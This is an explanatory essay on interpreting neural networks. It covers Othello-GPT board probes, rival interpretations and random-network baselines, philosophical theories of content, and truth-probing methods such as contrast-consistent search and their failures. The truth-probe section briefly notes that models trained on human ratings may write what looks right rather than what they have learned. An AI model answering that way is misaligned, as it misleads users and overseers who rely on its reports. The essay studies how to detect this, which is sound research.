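Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by training probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Their best probes, which were small neural networks, misclassified 1.7% of squares, or about one per board. The same kind of probe misclassified 26.2% of squares on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights.

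This control matters because a powerful probe might do the computation itself. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes the extreme case, a probe that extracts the list of moves from the activations and computes the board from scratch. Such a probe should also do fairly well on a random network, which preserves some information about the moves. These probes did not do well on one.

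The researchers then adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the probe classified a square differently, for example E6 as black instead of white. They did the same in each later layer and let the network finish its computation. If the altered board has ten legal moves, the network's ten most probable moves should now be those ten. Counting each legal move left out and each illegal move included as an error, they found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. On boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is more impressive, because the network can't have learned what to do on those boards from any game in its training data.

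### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues also tried simpler probes, which did badly. A linear probe multiplies each of the 512 numbers in an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, once for each possible answer:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂x₅₁₂

The probe picks the answer with the highest score. Probes of this kind were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, so the researchers concluded that the network stored the board in a more complicated form.

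*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports a different result after changing the labels. Its linear probes classified each square as empty, occupied by a disc of the player about to move ("mine"), or occupied by a disc of the other player ("yours"). On the same network, accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

In hindsight this makes sense, because the rules of Othello are the same for both players when stated in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's. A network that uses these categories needs only one set of rules. "Mine" normally means black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones, so a linear probe for black would have to reverse its weights every turn, but its weights are fixed. A probe with a hidden layer can account for whose turn it is, which is presumably how the earlier probes succeeded.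 The new labels also made editing simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction for that square to the activation, and this worked about as well as the older method.

They took the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are the obvious categories to anyone looking at a board, but a researcher who had tried only those labels and only linear probes would have missed the network's record of the board. They also gave an example from physics. Suppose a neuron in a model of gravity always equals the squared distance between two bodies. One could call it a distorted representation of distance, or a straightforward representation of distance squared, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

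So what an interpreter finds depends partly on the labels they use, but also on the network, since the researchers tried both sets of labels and only one gave accurate linear probes. An accurate label can still suggest too much. "Mine" suggests a player who owns the discs, but Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both sides. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) uses the labels "current" and "opponent" for the same categories, which fit the evidence equally well without suggesting a self.

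### Information and use

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet conditions drawn from each of the main theories of content. Othello-GPT is their main example for the two that concern information and causal power.

Fred Dretske based his theory of representation on information, in the sense that smoke carries information about fire. He defined a state as carrying the information that p if the probability of p, given the state and suitable background conditions, is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state make p more probable. Accurate probes show that Othello-GPT's activations carry information about the board in at least this weaker sense.

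The trouble is that information is easy to come by. The list of moves determines the board completely, so the network's input already carries all the information about the board that there is. In the notation of information theory,

I(board; activations) ≤ I(board; moves) = H(board)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another and H(board) is how uncertain someone would be about the board without any evidence. A sheet of paper with the moves written on it would do as well as any network on this measure. What training changed was the form of the information, so that a simple weighted sum is now enough to extract it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the general point that a system can share a great deal of information with something without having any state that represents it.

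A second condition, which Jerry Fodor held, is that a representation must have causal powers. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the interventions show that Othello-GPT's inner states meet this condition. The sheet of paper fails it because nothing in the sheet uses the position to produce a move.

But even if the network uses the state, the state could be about any of several things. An edit that changes a disc also changes which moves are legal, so perhaps the activations represent only the legal moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, offer some support for this. They trained several kinds of network on Othello and then trained them further on small datasets in which every board had an arbitrary label, 0 or 1. If a network organises games by their boards, it should give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same board. Transformers,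 the type of network Othello-GPT is, did so about 70% of the time, no better than a transformer not previously trained on Othello. All the networks were also more likely to confuse two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a network of another type to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

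These experiments show what a network readily learns next, which may differ from what its activations already contain. The probes give some reason to think that Othello-GPT represents more than legal moves. Many discs on a typical board don't affect which moves are legal next, so a network that represented only the legal moves would not need to encode them. Yet the linear probes correctly identify the state of nearly every square.

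### Structure and selection

A map represents a town partly because the distances between its marks match the distances between the streets. Structural theories of content require a similar match between inner states and the world. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which researchers showed GPT-3 grids of digits with examples of northerly and easterly positions only. The model could then name southerly and westerly positions correctly, which suggests that its states for the four directions are related to each other in the right way.

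Lee and colleagues looked for a match of this sort in Othello-GPT. Their probe has a list of numbers r for each square and a list f for each of the three things a square can be. From the activation it computes a table B that ties squares to their states:

score(square s is in state c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

The probe was given no information about which squares are next to each other. After training, though, about 60% of the lists most similar to a given square's list belonged to its neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their lists were. Some of this comes from the game, in which nearby squares tend to have related contents. The figure was 24% with random codes for real boards and 3% with randomly coloured boards. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself stores squares and colours as separate parts.

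The structure doesn't depend on what the squares are called. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled square names. The directions their probes found for the two games had an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 would mean the same direction. After a single rotation of each layer, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way.

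But structure alone can't determine what an inner state represents, because different things can have the same structure. Othello's starting position looks the same when rotated 180 degrees, and the rules don't change either, so a set of relations that fits the board also fits it upside down. Something else must determine that a direction in the network represents the corner A1 rather than the opposite corner, H8. The obvious candidate is the direction's connection with the network's input and output tokens.

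Ruth Millikan's theory belongs to a family called teleosemantics, on which the content of a state depends on its function, and its function depends on its history of selection. Toads, for instance, have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution favoured toads with these states because they caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is also a form of selection, since it favours weights that reduce prediction error. They don't think it matters that training adjusts weights in a chosen direction while mutations are random.

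On this view, Othello-GPT's activations represent the board if tracking the board is what reduced its errors. That is plausible, but it faces the same problem as the toad example, where selection would have favoured the toad's state whether it was about flies, food or small dark things. Similarly, training rewarded Othello-GPT for predicting moves, and rewarded an accurate record of the discs only to the extent that it helped. So we can't tell from the training history whether the activations represent the discs or the moves the discs allow. The history does explain how the network could get something wrong, because a state whose function is to match the board has failed if it doesn't.

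### Room for error

A representation can be false, but information in Dretske's sense cannot, and *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) treats this as a basic difference between the two. If a tree's rings carry the information that it is eighty years old, then it is eighty years old. Dretske tried to explain error with a learning period. On his account, a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of that period, and it is mistaken if it later occurs without that thing. A network's learning period has a clear end, when its weights stop changing. But as far as the probes can show, Othello-GPT's activations didn't match the board perfectly even then, so they may never have carried information about it in Dretske's strict sense.

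Harding, in a 2023 paper on language models that *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, made the possibility of error a condition in its own right. On this account, a pattern of activations represents some property only if it meets three conditions:

- *Information.* The pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use.* The system uses that information to perform its task.
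- *Misrepresentation.* It is possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

The interventions on Othello-GPT provide artificial cases of misrepresentation. After the edit, the activations represent E6 as black although the moves made it white, and the network predicts moves that would be right if E6 were black. Mistakes that occur without intervention would be better evidence. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves grows over the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The probes also become less accurate towards the end. A researcher could collect the illegal moves and check whether they would be legal on the board decoded by the probes. If they would, a false representation of the board is a good explanation of the mistake. If the network's moves are right for the real board but the decoded board is wrong,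 the error is probably in the probe.

*Representation in large language models* rejects the third condition. Harding argued for it on the grounds that representations should explain a system's successes and misrepresentations should explain its failures, and the paper replies that neither explains anything alone. This seems correct, since a mistake about a disc does no harm if it affects no legal move. But the condition is still worth keeping, because someone who can't say what it would mean for an activation to be wrong about E6 has shown only that the activation tends to occur when E6 is black, and not yet that it represents E6 as black.

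### A thousand local rules

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents Othello-GPT as a network that tracks a changing state of the world rather than just exploiting superficial statistics. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) suggests that it may have nothing so coherent. The researchers examined the network's neurons and found many small rules. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably now belong to that player. This rule fails when the disc on B4 or C4 is the other colour, and later layers have to correct the error. Neurons further on detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such arrangements, and the researchers found 610 neurons that each detect a group of them almost perfectly. Their best guess was that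 the network has learned "a bag of independent heuristics", though they couldn't rule out that it has also learned a single compact algorithm.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search and found short rules that describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. They also tested what the neurons do by switching some of them off. For example, a move to H3 may be legal because of a diagonal or a row. Switching off the neurons for the diagonal lowered the probability of the move much more in positions where the diagonal made it legal than in positions where the row did.

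All this counts against the idea that Othello-GPT learned the rules as a person would state them, in a general form that covers every square and direction. It counts less against the claim that the model represents the board. A typical rule that Singh and colleagues describe is "this square is empty, the next is theirs and the one after that is mine". Neurons that follow such rules need the state of each square as input, and the earlier layers seem to supply it. Rules fitted to the board as probes read it from the activations worked about as well as rules fitted to the true board, which suggests that the rules don't mention squares only because the researchers used the true board.

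Commenters on Lin and colleagues' work pointed out that fast parallel computation tends to look like a mass of local checks. A person can follow a game by updating the board after each of up to 60 moves. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and it can't start from the finished board it computed for the previous move, because that board becomes available too late in the computation. Even a tidy program that checks for legal moves in a loop runs as a long series of local checks.

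Chawla and colleagues provide further evidence that such networks represent the board. They trained networks on pairs of games with different rules, including one in which the player removes captured discs instead of flipping them. Directions that probes had found for one game worked almost as well for editing the board in the other. We would expect this if the network has a common record of which discs are where, but not if it has only separate shortcuts for predicting each game's legal moves.

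Some of Othello-GPT's predictions may still not rely on its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about halfway through a game, the network sometimes computes the correct moves in an earlier layer than the correct board state. This becomes more common towards the end, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Yet editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predicted moves in the expected way, so the network probably has several ways of finding legal moves.

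The quality of the representation also depends on the training data. A version of Othello-GPT that learned from about 112,000 championship games has a much less accurate record of the board, and even the best probes got 9.4% of squares wrong. Cao and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which this version accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. An unqualified claim that this version represents the board would be misleading. Goldstein and Levinstein allow for such cases, since they think the conditions for representation can be met to different degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some extent.

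### Represented but not believed

Nanda and colleagues describe their edits as changing "the model's belief state of the board". The edits changed what the network represented, but the experiment doesn't show that the network had any particular attitude to it, such as belief. Someone playing Othello can believe that E6 is white, imagine it black to see what would happen, and want it to be black. As far as anyone has shown, Othello-GPT uses its record of the board only to predict the next move. It doesn't represent a board without predicting from it, so it is hard to see why we should say that it believes E6 is white rather than that it supposes so.

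The Othello network also does not seem to want anything. The main version learned from random games, and it gives a disastrous legal move about the same probability as a brilliant one. The version trained on championship games favours moves like those experts make, but predicting an expert's next move does not require a preference about who wins. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that representations are not enough for beliefs and desires, which on their view also require stable dispositions to act. Evidence of a belief about E6 would have to come from a system that can represent the square as black in different ways, for instance as a fact and as a possibility, with different activations for each.

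## Interpretations that also fit untrained networks

The Othello probes did far worse on a network with random weights than on the trained one, which is a good reason to take their success seriously. But researchers have applied several popular interpretability methods to untrained networks and still found sentiments, concepts and even whole algorithms. If a method would find the same thing in an untrained network, its success on a trained one gives little reason to think that training put it there.

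In a similar case from neuroscience in 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the pictures. A scanner measures many spots at once, so some will appear to respond by chance unless the analysis corrects for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI research has a deeper problem than chance matches, because several incompatible explanations of a network can fit the evidence equally well.

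### What survives in a random network

One of that paper's experiments used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers ran 1,000 sentences from film reviews through it and trained a linear probe at each layer to tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones. They then repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with freshly randomised weights and calculated

p = (1 + number of random copies that did at least as well) / (1 + 100)

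A small p means random copies rarely match the real model. The probes on the real BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Their advantage over the random copies did grow in the later layers.

The likely explanation is that a random network scrambles its input without destroying all the information in it. Every occurrence of "dreadful" starts from the same list of numbers, even if those numbers are random, and some trace of the word survives the later layers. The probe learns that this trace goes with bad reviews, and it would have learned much the same thing if BERT had not been trained.

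In another experiment, researchers tried to recover the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. A probe on the embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variation. When the researchers kept the trained embeddings but randomised the layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was far too large to be due to chance, but much of the location information was already in the embeddings.

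Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the corresponding check for features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, along with randomised versions, and trained auxiliary networks to split the activations into features. A separate language model wrote a description of each feature in a sample, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially in the larger models. They dropped to about chance only when the researchers represented each word with new random numbers every time it occurred.

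The descriptions of the random networks' features may be accurate. For example, "responds to the word *bridge*" perfectly describes a feature that responds only to that word. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in trained networks responded to a wider variety in later layers. The description scores did not reflect this difference. This doubt applies less to Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature, because it also responded to pictures.

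### Swapping activations

Interventions should do better, since they test what a network does with its activations. A common test starts from a guess about the algorithm the network uses:

1. Choose an algorithm that computes some intermediate variable V on the way to its answer.
2. Choose a mapping that says which part of the network's activations stands for V.
3. Run the network on two inputs, x and x′.
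4. Run it on x again, but replace the part that stands for V with the corresponding part from the run on x′.
5. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give on x if V had the value it has on x′.

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps in which the outputs agree. Researchers usually conclude from a score near 100% that the network implements the algorithm.

Here is a case in which two different algorithms both score 100%. A small network controls a lamp with three switches and lights it when an odd number of them are up. Three units in its first layer copy the switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down. The next layer adds them, and the lamp comes on if the total is 1 or 3. Someone who had examined only the first layer might propose either of these algorithms:

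- *Left first.* Work out whether switches 1 and 2 differ. Light the lamp if they differ and switch 3 is down, or if they match and switch 3 is up.
- *Right first.* Work out whether switches 2 and 3 differ, and combine the answer with switch 1 in the same way.

For *left first*, units 1 and 2 together stand for the intermediate variable, and for *right first*, units 2 and 3 do. The original input is 1, 0, 0 and the other input is 0, 0, 1. Both inputs light the lamp.

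| Algorithm | Units from the other input | Activations after the swap | Prediction | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left first | 1 and 2 | 0, 0, 0 | off | off |
| Right first | 2 and 3 | 1, 0, 1 | off | off |

Both algorithms make correct predictions for all 64 pairs of inputs. Yet the network follows neither, because it counts how many switches are up and never compares two switches. A researcher would discover this by repeating the test on the next layer. That layer contains only the total, so the researcher could not swap in a different comparison of switches 1 and 2 while leaving switch 3 alone.

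Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used brute force to search for competing interpretations of the same network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two candidate algorithms on every group of units and found 159 mappings with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 parts of the network that could compute the function on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per part as a set of logic gates.

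Larger networks allowed more interpretations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, but adding tasks beyond four did not clearly reduce it further. A language model is far larger but also performs far more tasks, so it is hard to predict how many interpretations it would allow.

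These counts somewhat overstate the problem for anyone interested in beliefs. Many of the 159 mappings place the same algorithm in different units, and disagreement about where a network computes something can be fairly harmless. Disagreement about which intermediate results it computes is more serious, because the network may then make a judgement under one interpretation but not under another.

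### Any algorithm in any network

The mappings so far have been simple ones that pick out groups of units. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if researchers may use any mapping, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof's most important further assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that the network could still reach every possible output from every layer.

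The idea of the proof is that if every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated mapping can work as a lookup table. It can identify the inputs to the two runs, find the answer that the algorithm requires, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer. The network then passes the test as if it implemented the algorithm, even though the mapping computed the answer.

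Sutter and colleagues found such mappings in practice. They used sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. They used an invertible neural network as the mapping and trained it on many swaps. The algorithm then predicted the outputs of Pythia models with random weights after swaps with 100% accuracy, although these models could not do the task.

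In another experiment, the researchers knew the right answer because they had trained the network to follow the formula "(a and b) or (b and c)". The formula "b and (a or c)" always gives the same result, but an algorithm that follows it computes different intermediate variables. With only linear mappings allowed, the formula the network was trained to follow scored 100% at the layer they had trained, and the other scored about 75%. With non-linear mappings, the difference almost disappeared.

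### Rocks and walls

Philosophers had a version of this dispute before anyone looked for algorithms in language models. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. For example, a program might alternate between two states, A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so we can label its conditions in the first and third minutes "A" and those in the second and fourth "B". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, as the program requires. John Searle similarly claimed in 1990 that some pattern of molecular movements in the wall behind him had the same structure as the word processor WordStar. He concluded that whether something is a computer depends on how an observer chooses to describe it.

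Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an object implements a program only if it would also have followed the program in cases that never arose. A word processor, for example, would have shown a different letter if the user had pressed a different key. Putnam's labels don't meet this condition because they cover only what the rock did over four minutes. But Chalmers found the condition too weak. If a rock has a clock and a dial attached, one can define a program's states by combinations of the time and the dial setting, and the rock will then meet the condition for any program without inputs. He therefore also required that each of the many components of an interesting program's state correspond to a separate part of the object.

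The swap test applies the counterfactual condition by checking what the network would have done if V had been different. But the mappings in Sutter and colleagues' theorem don't meet the requirement about separate parts. They can blend all the units in a layer before dividing the result into variables, so a variable need not have any units to itself, which resembles the clock and dial example. When the researchers allowed only mappings that assign separate units to each variable, the scores were generally the lowest. Chalmers's full answer to Putnam therefore also excludes many of the strange mappings. It doesn't guarantee a single reading, because both algorithms for the lamp assign separate units to their variables.

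### Rival translations and rival thought logs

W. V. Quine raised the corresponding problem for meaning in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist notices that speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", since one is never present without the other. Pointing twice and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one wouldn't settle the matter, because the linguist must also translate "is the same as", and an unusual translation of that phrase can compensate for an unusual translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that there would then be no fact about which was right.

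Davidson accepted some indeterminacy but found it less alarming. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. Some rival interpretations of networks are surely like this, and Méloux and colleagues excluded those that differed only in which value they called 0 and which they called 1.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, applies the problem to the thought log that Chalmers proposes. If interpretationists are right about what attitudes are, and several incompatible sets of attitudes explain an agent equally well, a log has no single series of beliefs and intentions to record. Its entries would depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or justify stricter constraints on interpretation.

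It is easy to construct such a case with numbers. An agent values a ticket that pays a prize if it rains. According to one log, the agent's credence in rain is 0.9 and the prize is worth 10 points to it. According to another, the credence is 0.45 and the prize is worth 20 points in the rain. The expected value is the same:

0.9 × 10 = 0.45 × 20 = 9

If a prize's value may depend on the weather, one can adjust the values for dry days as well, so that both logs predict every choice the agent makes among such bets, even though the agent expects rain according to only one of them.

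We can use Lewis's principle of charity to choose the log with the more reasonable belief. If the agent has just read a forecast that gives a 90% chance of rain, that is the first log. Unlike Quine's linguist, someone who can look inside the agent can also search its activations for a quantity that changes with the forecast but not with the prize. If later computations use that quantity as a probability, it is a good candidate for the agent's credence.

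Giving up interpretationism solves less of the problem than the abstract suggests, because a representationalist still needs evidence that identifies the right inner state, and the competing explanations that Méloux and colleagues found were about inner states. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar point about researchers who think that a network has one true algorithm.

### Removing rivals and reducing their number

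That paper borrows the term *identifiable* from statistics. Each explanation e implies answers to questions about the network, such as what it would output after a certain intervention, and one can measure how far these answers are wrong on average:

L(e) = average, over the questions q, of the difference between e's answer to q and the network's

The task of explaining a network is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted explanations has the lowest error. Researchers can get closer to a single best explanation by permitting fewer explanations or asking more questions. As long as some permitted explanation is perfect, an extra question cannot increase the number of perfect ones.

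A rule that permits only simple mappings excludes the lookup tables. In the task about Juana and Kristi, the linear score stayed fairly close to the model's performance as it learned, while a complicated mapping scored nearly 100% from the start. But this rule is right only if networks store the relevant information in a simple form, and sometimes they don't. Sutter and colleagues cite a study in which a language model represented the days of the week as points around a circle. They find the linear results more believable but admit they can't formally justify this. The rule also doesn't guarantee a single explanation, since the rival algorithms for the lamp rely on about the simplest mappings there are.

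Preferring the smallest explanation has a similar problem. Suppose a network copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The network still works if we delete either unit, so "A does it" and "B does it" both seem to fit, and they are equally simple. We can rule out both by intervening on the units. If the input is 0 and we set A to 1, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the explanation that only B matters. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A matters, which leaves only the explanation that includes both units. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will rule out the wrong explanations.

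Testing on new inputs is the best remedy for the result about Pythia. When Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, the trained network still scored 100%, but the random network's score collapsed, as it would if the mapping were a lookup table with no entries for the new names. Researchers should repeat the intervention on the new inputs and not only check that the activations look right. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found that when prompts were reworded or otherwise changed, features for particular names in the smallest version of GPT-2 could respond as before while having a much weaker effect on the output. New inputs don't help, however, when two explanations agree on every input, as with the lamp, where both algorithms are right about all eight possible inputs.

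Comparing a trained network with random ones shows whether training contributed to a result. It takes little compute, since 20 random copies can be enough to bring p below 0.05. But it doesn't distinguish between two interpretations that both fit the trained network and both fail on the random ones. And if the trained network scores the same as the random ones, it may still contain the information and use it.

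Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that share them really resemble one another. Being green, for example, is more natural than being green until 2050 and blue afterwards. He thought that if two interpretations fit a person's behaviour equally well, the one with the more natural contents is correct. He meant naturalness to be part of what makes an interpretation correct, not just a rule of thumb for choosing one. If he was right, "gavagai" presumably does mean "rabbit", and Quine was wrong to conclude that there is no fact about what it means.

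This would remove many bizarre readings that no experiment could exclude. But it has to remain a tie-breaker. "Mine" and "yours" gave a better account of Othello-GPT than black and white did, even though black and white seem more natural properties of a disc. Naturalness also can't help when both readings are ordinary. "This sentence is true" and "most people would accept this sentence" are both natural things for a network to represent. To tell them apart, a researcher needs true sentences that most people would reject.

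## Truth probes and what would make a signal a belief

Researchers can supply true sentences that most people would reject, but only on subjects where they know the truth themselves. A truth detector would be most useful to them on the other subjects. A model trained to imitate people's writing can repeat their misconceptions, and one trained on people's ratings can learn to write what looks right to them, so its answers may not reflect everything it has learned. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model holds true by using only its activations, without relying on the model's answers or knowing the correct answers.

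### A statement and its negation

An ordinary probe needs examples labelled "true" and "false". Burns and colleagues replaced the labels with a fact of logic, which is that a clear yes-or-no question can't have both answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works like this:

1. Write out each question twice, as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activation at the last token.
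3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe to turn each activation into a number p between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true.

Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

L = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

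The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to zero. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" in the question about cats. Then

L = (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05

whereas giving 0.5 to both would cost 0.25. To answer the question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.85 here, and says "yes" because this is above 0.5.

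The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and counted the better one, so no probe could score below 50%. Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probes averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. In another test, they began the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA imitated the mistakes, and its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of the probe on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe was evidently not just detecting the answer the model was about to give.

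### A perfect score for any property

The method assumes that few things in a network besides truth behave consistently under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this kind of consistency can't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether someone called Alice would answer "yes". Let the probe give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text if she would, and the reverse if she wouldn't. In the first case the loss is

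(1 − (1 − 0))² + min(1, 0)² = 0

and the second case also gives zero. The probe gets a perfect score even if Alice is always wrong, and a coin tossed once for each question would do as well. The proof shows only that such probes exist. Which one training finds depends on what is prominent in the activations, and that could still be truth.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how the probes respond to distractions in the prompt. They asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With these words added, the probes did no better than chance on the reviews, and many predicted the random word perfectly. When each prompt instead said either that Alice thought the review was positive or that she thought it was negative, the probes predicted her opinion. This doesn't show that they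 had found a representation of what Alice thinks, because, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the probes may have detected only whether the last word matched the word in the sentence about her.

In a further experiment, the prompt contained no such word for the probes to match. It showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She sorted them correctly unless the topic was a company, in which case she always got it wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, although they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in the random numbers they started from.

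In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) gave LLaMA 30B simple sentences and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", with no added distractions. Their probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. In the last layer, the average probability was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. The probes had therefore learned to detect the word "not", even though subtracting the averages should have prevented this.

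Labels did not solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes on labelled sentences about six subjects, including animals and cities, following a method Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had published earlier that year. The probes were right 83% of the time on scientific facts, a subject not in their training data, but only 41% of the time on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised the accuracy on negated facts only to 53%.

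Later probes handle negation much better. In 2024, *Truth is Universal* reported 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) suggests that the choice of layer explains some of the failures. Probes trained on plain statements in layers 4 to 10 classified nearly all negated statements backwards, but those trained in the middle layers generalized well to them. So a probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong layer.

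### Four standards

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four standards for counting a signal inside a model as a belief. A signal can meet them to a greater or lesser degree. They recommend looking inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on it. Economists, for example, measure people's beliefs by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not want it.

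The first standard is *accuracy*. The signal should be right about well-settled matters that the model has had ample opportunity to learn, because beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success, and true beliefs explain it better than false ones. Lewis's principle of charity is less strict, since it only requires us to attribute the beliefs that someone ought to have given their evidence, including reasonable mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein chose truth because it is easier to check. But the sentences that researchers can safely label as true are also easy to verify online, acceptable to scientists and believed by most Westerners. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would pass the test, just as the probes that failed on negated sentences had passed it on plain ones.

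*Coherence* means that the signal respects logic and meaning. It should give the same value to "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", and it should handle "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" as well as either half. Researchers can test this without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still sum to 1. Contrast-consistent search relies on coherence alone, and it fails because too many other things are coherent. For any property B of a sentence x, such as being commonly believed,

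Pr(x is true and B) + Pr(x is false or not B) = 1

More logical tests would rule out some of these rivals, but never truth in some other possible world, such as the world of a perfectly consistent novel.

*Uniformity* requires that the same decoding method work for every subject. It is the standard that matters most to anyone who hopes to use a probe where nobody knows the answers. One test is to train a probe on one kind of sentence and try it on another. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did this in 2023, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares some of their results with what a classifier could achieve from the wording alone. Probes trained on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" were right about "x is smaller than y" 7% of the time in a model with 13 billion weights, and 55% of the time in one with 70 billion. A classifier that used only the wording got every sentence wrong, as it would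 if it had learned to associate a high first number with truth. The larger model's 55% is therefore close to guessing, but much better than the wording alone would predict.

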